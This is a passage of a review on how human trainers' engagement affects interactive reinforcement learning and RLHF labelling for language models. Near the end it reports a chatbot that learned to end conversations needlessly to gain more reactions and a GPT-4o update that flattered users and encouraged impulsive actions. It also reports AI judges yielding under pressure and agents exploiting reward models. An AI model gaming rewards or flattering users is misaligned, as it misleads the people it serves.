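Cui and colleagues tested this live with ten new people, each for one session. Nine of the ten agents earned more than an agent that moved at random. In seven sessions, the agent ended up giving the highest probability to values that lead to the best driving. This is a better test than replaying recordings, but the sample is small and random driving is easy to beat.

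The network also worked to some extent on a second task, in which 14 of the original viewers watched a robot arm sort rubbish. The researchers averaged its readings of all 14 faces, which an agent with a single trainer couldn't do, and used the averages to rank eight recorded movements. The ranking agreed fairly well with the true one, with a Kendall's τ of 0.70 (p = 0.034), where identical rankings score 1 and random ones average 0.

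Before building the network, the six researchers tried its task themselves, watching the viewers' faces beside a disguised version of the game. Five did better than chance, but only one significantly better. If attentive people have trouble reading these reactions, a designer shouldn't expect to learn much from a single glance at a trainer.

The viewers sat in an isolated room, concentrated on the taxi and had money at stake. Cui and colleagues point out that people usually have their own tasks to attend to. An agent that reads faces saves the trainer from pressing keys, but she still has to watch the agent and care how it does.

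The same is true of brain signals, which Poole and Lee call *intrinsic feedback*. When someone notices an error, electrodes on her scalp can pick up a dip in voltage after roughly 80 to 300 milliseconds and a peak after 200 to 500. The response is automatic, and she doesn't have to express it visibly. But she has to wear the electrodes, and she can't respond to an error she didn't see.

Other patterns in the recordings are associated with attention and frustration. These might be more useful here than another source of reward, because they could help an agent distinguish a silent trainer who is watching from one who has stopped paying attention.

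### Learning a stand-in for the trainer

A TAMER agent has a model of its trainer's reward and keeps acting on it after she leaves. But it can't improve by rewarding itself with the model's predictions. If the reward h equals the prediction Ĥ(s, a), the error h − Ĥ(s, a) is zero and no weight changes. An agent can learn more from such a model if it also considers later rewards, because it can then look for actions that lead to situations the trainer would like.

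In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) built an agent of this kind, with a discount factor of 0.99. Fifty people with no prior knowledge of the tasks or the algorithms each watched it learn for 10 minutes per task. They rated it by moving the mouse over a scale from −1 to 1 instead of pressing keys, so the agent received a rating at every time step. Meanwhile, a neural network learned to predict the ratings, and it then supplied the ratings in the person's place for another 10 minutes.

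The agent had to bowl, find a treasure in a maze, or catch an opponent in a game of hide-and-seek. It added the rating to each task's own reward. In the maze and in hide-and-seek, the task's reward was −1 per time step and +10 for success.

This combination happens to prevent positive circuits, in which a far-sighted agent goes round in circles to collect praise. Since a rating can't exceed 1 and every step subtracts 1, the agent can't accumulate a positive total reward before it reaches the goal.

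In bowling, all the methods did about equally well. In the maze and hide-and-seek, Zhang and colleagues report that their agent's success rate was up to 30 per cent higher than that of the same reinforcement learning algorithm without a trainer. Their agent also matched that algorithm's performance in half the training time. It beat a version of Deep TAMER (TAMER with a deep network) that they had adapted to these tasks.

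It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the stand-in, because the agent was still receiving the task's own reward in the second 10 minutes. The researchers checked the stand-in by looking at examples of its predictions. To measure its contribution, they could have copied each agent at the 10-minute mark and let one copy continue with the stand-in and the other with the task's reward alone.

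The mouse scale has a drawback too. A trainer who looks away while using the mouse would presumably keep sending the last value she chose, whereas with keys she would send nothing and the agent could skip those steps. If she answers her phone with the cursor near the top of the scale, the agent receives steady praise, and the model that stands in for her learns to predict that praise.

### When a trainer's standards change

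Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reused the ratings from these 50 people to build better stand-ins for them. They found that the same person often gave very different ratings when an agent behaved in nearly the same way at different times. They attribute this to trainers first rewarding an agent for trying and later expecting results.

Changing standards can mislead a stand-in that learns to predict the ratings themselves. Suppose a trainer always prefers exploring to standing still but becomes stricter over time. Early on, the agent mostly stands still, and later it mostly explores:

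| Behaviour | Early ratings | Late ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0.2 (90 times) | −0.6 (10 times) | 0.12 |
| Exploring | 0.5 (10 times) | −0.2 (90 times) | −0.13 |

Exploring gets the higher rating in both periods, but standing still has the higher average overall because the agent did most of its standing still while the trainer was generous. If the stand-in can't distinguish early situations from late ones, it will reward the agent for standing still.

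Ji and Chen avoid this by comparing only ratings that the trainer gave within five seconds of each other. Each five-second window contains 10 ratings and therefore 45 pairs. In each pair, the behaviour with the higher rating counts as preferred, unless the ratings differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale, in which case the pair counts as a tie. The stand-in learns a reward r for each stretch of behaviour, such that the probability of the trainer preferring A to B is

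P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so a trainer can lower all her ratings without changing what the stand-in learns.

In bowling, the agents trained on human ratings for 5 minutes, then without people for another 15. In the other tasks, they trained for 10 minutes with ratings and another 50 without people. With ratings from the 15 people who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests, the new stand-ins produced better agents than the original ones in all three tasks. With ratings from all 50 people, the new stand-ins did slightly worse than the original ones in the maze. Ji and Chen show these results in graphs but don't state the size of the gains.

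The result for all 50 people shows the limits of the method. Comparing neighbouring ratings corrects for standards that change slowly, but not for careless ratings. The inconsistency the researchers found could come from either of these, or from trainers judging an agent against its own recent behaviour, as in the experiment with the virtual dog.

### Repeating the trainer's mistakes

A stand-in learns the trainer's wishes only from her ratings, so it learns her errors too. In the maze, a trainer giving two ratings per second for 10 minutes would supply 1,200 ratings. At the same rate, the stand-in would supply 6,000 more over the next 50 minutes. Suppose the trainer approved whenever the agent followed a wall, because this looked systematic. If she were still there, she might notice that the agent kept passing the same corner and change her mind, but the stand-in would keep giving positive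 ratings.

The agent can also make the errors worse. It seeks the most reward, which may lead it to a situation the trainer never rated, where the stand-in's prediction is far too high. The boat-racing agent exploited its programmed reward function in much the same way.

To reduce individual errors, Ji and Chen have all 50 stand-ins vote on each pair of behaviours, then train a final stand-in on the average of their votes. This method did best overall. In the maze and in hide-and-seek, it even did better than a detailed reward function that experts had written for the task. The stand-ins of the 15 people with the lowest test scores cast between 29 and 30 per cent of the winning votes, about their share of the group, so they evidently voted with the majority nearly as often as the other stand-ins.

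Voting works well when people make different mistakes. If 50 people were each independently right 70 per cent of the time, the majority would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. But if most of them wrongly believed that following a wall was a good way to search, the vote would be wrong too. And when people want different things from an agent, as Cobot's users did, the majority overrules anyone with unusual tastes.

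With voting, each person still gives only 10 minutes in the maze, but the final stand-in draws on 500 minutes of human input. That much input is worthwhile if thousands of people will use the same agent, but not if the agent is for one household.

### Asking only when it is worth the interruption

An agent could instead keep the trainer available and let her do something else most of the time. A designer then has to decide when a question is worth the interruption. Let q be the probability that the trainer will find something to correct, and G the gain from a correction. Looking up from her work costs her c_look, and giving advice costs a further c_advise. The agent should ask if

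q × (G − c_advise) > c_look

Suppose a correction is worth 200 points, and the trainer's effort is equivalent to losing 15 points when she looks up and another 20 when she gives advice. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent is about to make a mistake, asking has an expected value of 0.1 × (200 − 20) = 18 points, slightly more than the 15 points for looking up. At 5 per cent the expected value is only 9 points, so the agent should not ask.

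In practice nobody knows these numbers exactly, so *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) uses simple thresholds instead. The student is an agent learning to play Pac-Man from the game's points, and a teacher can tell it which move to make next, up to a fixed number of times. Earlier research had assumed that the teacher watches every move until this advice runs out. Here, the student decides whether to ask for attention. If it asks, the teacher looks at the game and decides whether to give advice. The teacher then keeps watching until the student no longer needs help.

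Both decisions can depend on the *importance* of a state, which is the difference between the values of the best and the worst action:

I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

If the teacher values the three available moves at 900, 850 and 600 points, the importance is 300. That is above the teacher's threshold of 200, so it corrects the student if the student is about to make the wrong move.

The student has to use its own, less reliable estimates. Suppose it values the same moves at 415, 400 and 390. It calculates an importance of 25, below its threshold of 50, so it doesn't ask for help, and a ghost may eat it. Amir and colleagues also tried having the student ask when the difference is below 30, because similar values suggest that it can't tell the moves apart. The student would then ask for help here, but it would also interrupt the teacher when all the moves are equally good. Under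 a third rule, the student asks when the current state is unlike any it has seen.

When the teacher watched constantly and corrected only important mistakes, the student averaged 3,056 points after 200 training games. The next best method in which the teacher or the student alone decided when advice was given reached 2,688. But a teacher correcting only important mistakes had to watch for about 90 games before it used up its advice, compared with about 10 when it corrected every mistake. Amir and colleagues report that having the teacher and student jointly decide when advice was given required less attention than constant watching and led to similar learning gains.

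They measure attention by the number of states the teacher has to look at and by the time until the advice runs out. The number of states matters more to someone in a partly automated car, who will be there anyway but may not be watching the road, while the time matters more to an expert who has come to a laboratory to train a robot. A selective rule can reduce the number of states but increase the time, because the advice lasts longer and the teacher has to remain available.

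The teacher in these experiments was another program. Unlike a person, it could stop and start watching without losing its place, and it wasn't bothered by questions. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) describes research by Cakmak and Thomaz in which teachers became bored and frustrated when a learner asked too many questions. Some reported that they would "turn their brain off". But *EgoAsk* found that questions from a household robot aren't always unwelcome.

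A more basic weakness is that a student can be confidently wrong. If its own estimates rate a bad habit highly, it won't ask about that habit, and the teacher won't be looking. Occasional checks at random moments would catch some of these errors but would also cause some unnecessary interruptions.

### Letting people say more

A trainer could convey more information with each signal. Bignold and colleagues compare judging an agent's last action with advising it on its next one, and they measure the difference in *bits*. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A good-or-bad judgement carries at most one bit. Naming the right action out of n carries log₂(n) bits, or three bits if there are eight actions.

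The gap is usually larger than this, because the two answers are rarely equally likely. If an agent knows nothing and tries one of eight actions, the answer will be "bad" seven times out of eight, and it will rule out only one action. The average judgement then carries

⅛ × log₂(8) + ⅞ × log₂(8/7) ≈ 0.54 bits

An agent that tries the actions one by one needs an average of 4.4 accurate judgements to identify the right one, whereas a single accurate piece of advice is enough.

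This saves effort only if people are able and willing to give accurate advice. Bignold and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which advice usually helped an agent more than judgements did, but a simulated trainer had supplied both. They therefore recruited 20 people with no knowledge of machine learning. Ten judged an agent's actions and the other ten recommended actions to it.

Although advice was the harder form of teaching, the people who gave it were more accurate, helped for longer and gave more input per attempt at the task. They also thought the agent followed their input better.

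One possible reason is that advice has a visible effect. When someone recommends a move and the agent makes it, she can see that it followed her advice. A judgement may not change what the agent does until it is next in a similar situation, and one of the likelier reasons trainers stop is that they believe their reward has no effect. Testing this would require an agent that sometimes follows advice only after a delay. If people advising that agent gave up as early as those who gave judgements, the visible response would explain the difference.

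The difference in accuracy may partly depend on how one measures it. If a judgement counts as accurate only when it agrees with the best possible action, then praising a clumsy agent for a slight improvement counts as an error, even though the trainer may have meant to praise the improvement. Advice doesn't have this ambiguity, because a recommended action either is the best one or isn't. With ten people in each group, a few unusually patient advisers could also have affected the result for duration.

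Advice becomes harder to give as the number of possible actions grows. Someone who can easily approve or disapprove of a Tetris placement may struggle to pick the best one from a long list before the piece lands. Bad advice can also do lasting harm. If a trainer mistakenly steers an agent away from a useful action, the agent may never try it.

A demonstration gives the agent even more information, since it contains a whole sequence of actions. When Li and colleagues began training in the 30-square maze with a demonstration, the average share of negative rewards also fell, from 78 to 67 per cent. Trainers may find the work more pleasant when they have less to punish, but the trainer in this experiment was one of the researchers.

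### What each approach saves

| Approach | What the trainer saves | What she still has to do | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading faces | Key presses | Watch the agent and care about the result | 498 museum visitors after exclusions, with learning tested on recordings (Li and colleagues); 17 viewers and 10 more in a live test (Cui and colleagues) |
| Learning a stand-in | Time, once she has finished rating | Rate the agent continuously for 5 to 10 minutes | 50 people (Zhang and colleagues); the same people's recordings (Ji and Chen) |
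| Asking selectively | Concentration between questions | Stay available and switch tasks quickly | A program as teacher (Amir and colleagues) |
| Taking advice | Repeated judgements | Work out the right action | 20 people (Bignold and colleagues) |

Learning a stand-in for the trainer most clearly saves real trainers effort, because they can leave after 10 minutes. But those 10 minutes may be more tiring than 10 minutes of giving feedback with keys, since trainers have to keep their rating constantly up to date. Selective questions address the need to concentrate most directly, but Amir and colleagues' evidence for them includes no human teachers. Of the main studies in the table, only Bignold and colleagues' was designed to compare how long people were willing to continue with different ways of teaching.

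A designer could also combine these approaches. A person's answer would be especially useful when the stand-ins in Pref-GUIDE are almost evenly split over two behaviours. The agent could ask the trainer only in these cases, and ask for the right action instead of a judgement. To test whether this saves effort, researchers could give trainers a second task, such as proofreading, and measure how much of it they complete while the agent learns.

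## Does trainer engagement matter for language models?

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT also learn from human feedback, but with them low engagement tends to produce bad labels instead of missing ones. When a TAMER trainer gets bored and stops pressing keys, the agent skips those time steps. A bored worker who is paid to compare a language model's answers still has to click on one of them to reach the next pair, and that click looks the same as a considered one.

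### How preference labelling works

In the usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a language model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Researchers use many people's choices to train a *reward model*, a program that gives any answer a score. They then adjust the language model so its answers score higher. The *Bradley–Terry model* relates scores to choices, as it does for Ji and Chen's stand-ins. If one answer scores d points more than the other, people should prefer it with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), so they should choose an answer that leads by 2.2 points about 90 per cent of the time.

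The labeller may be a user of the product, but she is often a paid worker. According to *Users as Annotators* (2025), major companies employ full-time teams of labellers. She judges finished answers, so her delay in responding causes no credit assignment problem. The company pools her choices with other people's, so the reward model represents the group's preferences rather than hers. She usually doesn't see the language model improve, because the company trains it after she has finished. TAMER trainers may stop giving reward when they believe it has no effect. A labeller's single choice does have almost no effect, but a paid labeller has her pay as a reason to continue.

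Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe carelessness with a simple model: a labeller either judges a pair properly or flips a coin. Suppose careful people prefer the first answer 90 per cent of the time, and she is careful with 60 per cent of pairs. She then picks the first answer with probability

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

A reward model trained on such labels would score the two answers 1.0 points apart instead of 2.2. It would still rank them correctly, and more labels can make up for the noise. She would need to label about three and a half times as many pairs to teach as much, according to the formula for progress per response derived from Loftin's model. But extra labels don't correct a habit that labelers share, such as picking the longer answer when tired.

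### Do labellers tire?

There is little direct evidence of fatigue in preference labelling. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that quality declined less over long sessions with a new labelling method than with a plain choice between two answers. However, each method had only five labellers, and the researchers had invented the new method themselves. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that a labeller's changing state could distort the data and that developers should check for this.

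One obstacle is that standard preference datasets don't record how long people take to choose, as *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out. Response times are also hard to interpret. A fast choice can mean that one answer was obviously better or that the labeller hardly read either one. *ResponseRank* (2025) found that response time is only a weak sign of how strongly people preferred an answer.

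In another labelling task, reported in *WarBias* (2026), 34 unpaid volunteers checked Ukrainian sentences for a test of language models' stereotypes about veterans and displaced people, accepting or rejecting one card at a time. On the first five cards of a session, they rejected 31.3 per cent and took a median of 44.0 seconds per card. After the fiftieth card, they rejected 6.9 per cent and took a median of 17.4 seconds. Most of the fall in rejections came after card 20.

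Part of this fall reflects who stayed, because the six people who reviewed the most cards rejected fewer overall. But each of the six also rejected fewer cards after their twentieth than before it, which would happen by chance only once in 64 times. Later cards may also have contained fewer faults, because the app served disputed and previously flagged cards first. The app also planted an error in about one card in ten, and people caught 80 per cent of these errors. If they missed more of them late in a session, that would be good evidence of fatigue, but *WarBias* gives only the overall rate.

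Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who judged the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Agreement between them fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random choice would give. Two of the students also gave longer and longer runs of the same label, as people do when they stop paying attention. Both trends look like fatigue, but the changes in the students' speed don't fit that explanation. They sped up most between the first two batches, while agreement was still high, and agreement fell most sharply after their speed had levelled off.

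The researchers found that agreement was more closely linked to scheduling. It was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Coursework deadlines had probably spread out the later batches. Fatigue could still have played a part, since a student who is tired of a task may put it off. The near-perfect agreement on tweets labelled within a minute could also mean that the students were working together.

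### How stable are people's choices?

A labeller can be unreliable without being tired. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, we would expect this figure if people chose their usual side 80 per cent of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Slight preferences were less stable than strong ones, so the researchers tested their models using only the strong ones. They had also discarded 151 of the main study's 972 judgements because of missing answers, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour.

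Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 workers on Prolific, a website for paid online studies, to choose between chatbot answers and explain their choices. On four trials per worker, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Workers noticed only 9 per cent of the 200 swaps. This suggests that many people hold these preferences weakly, though it doesn't show that their original choices were wrong, since a worker may choose well and then forget which answer she chose.

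Wu then reversed some of the labels in a public dataset and trained reward models on the result. Halving the average gap between the scores of better and worse answers took 16 per cent reversed labels in a small model and 33 per cent in a larger one. With 10 per cent reversed, the share of pairs ranked correctly fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a company that checked only that share could miss the problem. Reversing 30 per cent of the labels did far more harm when Wu picked the closest pairs, where a tired labeller seems most likely to guess, than when he picked the clearest.

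*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined inconsistent labellers in two existing feedback datasets. Removing the most inconsistent labellers changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Removing people at random would also change some close majorities, so inconsistency may not account for the whole figure. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often answer questions on which they have no real opinion. If so, rest and higher pay would do little to improve their labels.

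### Checks and bonuses

Employers can catch careless labelling by mixing in *golden questions*, pairs of answers for which they already know the correct choice. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, gave 90 Prolific workers nine pairs each and asked which answer was safer. Two of the nine were golden, and workers who got both right earned a bonus worth half their base pay. Half the workers saw golden pairs that looked like all the others, while the rest saw the same pairs containing an instruction to pick a particular answer.

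| Golden pairs | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, both golden pairs right | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Looked like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Ordinary-looking golden pairs separated careful workers from careless ones slightly better than the other golden pairs did. Over seven pairs, the gap between careful and careless workers was about 0.8 of a question with the ordinary-looking pairs and 0.5 with the others, which is a small difference for groups of 45. The experiment also can't show whether a bonus makes people more careful, because every worker could earn one.

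Golden questions need clear answers, so they are poor at detecting guesses on close pairs, where wrong labels did the most harm in Wu's experiment. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues instead propose checking whether a labeller agrees with herself, which doesn't require a correct answer.

They also calculate how a worker might respond to different kinds of pay. With a single bonus for reaching a pass mark, more checks make it almost certain that a careful worker will pass, so she can relax a little and still earn the bonus. The employer's loss from being unable to observe her effort shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. If her pay rises steadily with her score, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Going from 10 to 100 checks would cut the loss to about a fifth with the single bonus and to a tenth with pay that rises with the score. These results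 depend on assumptions about how workers weigh money against effort, and an experiment would have to confirm them.

### Ratings that users volunteer

Many chatbots let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. These users resemble TAMER trainers more than paid labellers do, because they can stay silent and their silence is ambiguous. But they may not share the trainers' habit of mostly giving praise. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), which looked for feedback in users' messages to chatbots, found that praise was rare and that later messages often contained complaints. Users have more reason to write back when an answer is bad, because complaining may get them a better one.

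Training on volunteered ratings can also reward the wrong behavior. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a chatbot to earn more "Love Reactions" from users, then randomly assigned users to one of three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. Users left more of these reactions when training had given them more weight, but the version with the most weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily. This resembles "you get what you measure", except that the training process, rather than the people giving feedback, optimized the measure.

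OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI writes that such feedback can favour agreeable answers and that it "likely" amplified the shift. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, among other things, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change "may have played a part" once combined. It believes that together the changes weakened the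 main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It doesn't estimate how much each change contributed.

Tests on a small number of users before the release had suggested that people liked the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. More ratings of the same kind would probably not have prevented this, since users may have been honestly reporting what pleased them at the time.

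### When software supplies the labels

Developers now replace many human labels with automatic ones. In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer against a known solution or run the code, and the result serves as the reward. For more open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes *rubrics*, lists of criteria that another language model uses to score each answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) covers AI-generated preference labels, which help when it is hard to get enough labels from people.

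Automatic checks and AI judges don't get bored, but an AI judge can be unreliable in other ways. Wu asked fifteen language models to choose between answers, then calmly told each one that it had chosen the other answer. Nine almost never accepted this, while the other six accepted it in 4 to 33 per cent of trials. When Wu instead pressed the models to change their choices, the median model did so 91 per cent of the time. A judge that scores each answer once, with no further conversation, wouldn't face that pressure.

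AI labels can still compare well with human ones. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that when language models sorted texts into categories, their agreement with human coders closely followed the coders' agreement with each other. Online crowd workers were less reliable. Long sessions are unlikely to explain the difference, because the researchers gave them only 20 texts per task to limit fatigue.

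People still supply labels for tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preference judgements and rubrics as the two main kinds of supervision for such tasks, and says it is an open question whether rubrics generated from reference answers are as informative as those that experts write for professional work. Because language models produce answers faster than people can judge them, *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) proposes collecting experts' written comments from time to time and using them to update an automatic reward model. However, its experiments used a stronger language model in place of human experts.

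We can't tell from the methods alone how many human labels companies still buy. But if software takes over the answers that are easy to check, people will increasingly judge the hard and contested ones, where careless labels are also hardest to detect.

### Which TAMER findings carry over?

Few of the findings about TAMER trainers have a direct test in this work on language models:

| Finding or remedy | Status for language models | Reason |
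|---|---|---|
| Trainers give less reward over time | Does not apply to paid comparisons; plausible but untested for user ratings | A paid labeller has to answer every item, but a user can stop rating |
| Agents can learn from silence | Does not apply to paid comparisons; plausible but untested for user ratings | Only users can leave an answer unrated |
| Trainers mostly praise | Does not apply to comparisons; tested in chats, with the opposite result | One answer has to win a comparison, and chat users seldom praise |
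| Praise fades as the agent improves | Does not apply to comparisons; plausible but untested for user ratings | A comparison records only which answer is better |
| Deliberate mistakes may draw more reward | Does not apply to paid comparisons | More mistakes can't produce more labels when every item already needs one |
| Showing the learner's progress or uncertainty affects engagement | Plausible but untested | Labellers usually don't see what the model has learned |
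| Leaderboards increase reward | Plausible but untested | *WarBias* ranked volunteers by cards checked times accuracy on planted errors, but had no group without a ranking |
| A model can stand in for the trainer | Tested | Reward models do this for a whole group of people |
| More reward doesn't guarantee better learning | Tested | Users left more "Love Reactions" for a chatbot that had begun to end conversations needlessly |

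The effect of showing progress would be fairly easy to test. An employer could regularly show a random half of its labellers examples of how their group's choices had changed the model's answers. Both halves would see some pairs twice, at random points early and late in a session. If the examples helped, labellers who saw them should repeat their own choices more often late in the session, and a reward model trained on their labels should better predict the choices of a separate, carefully checked group.
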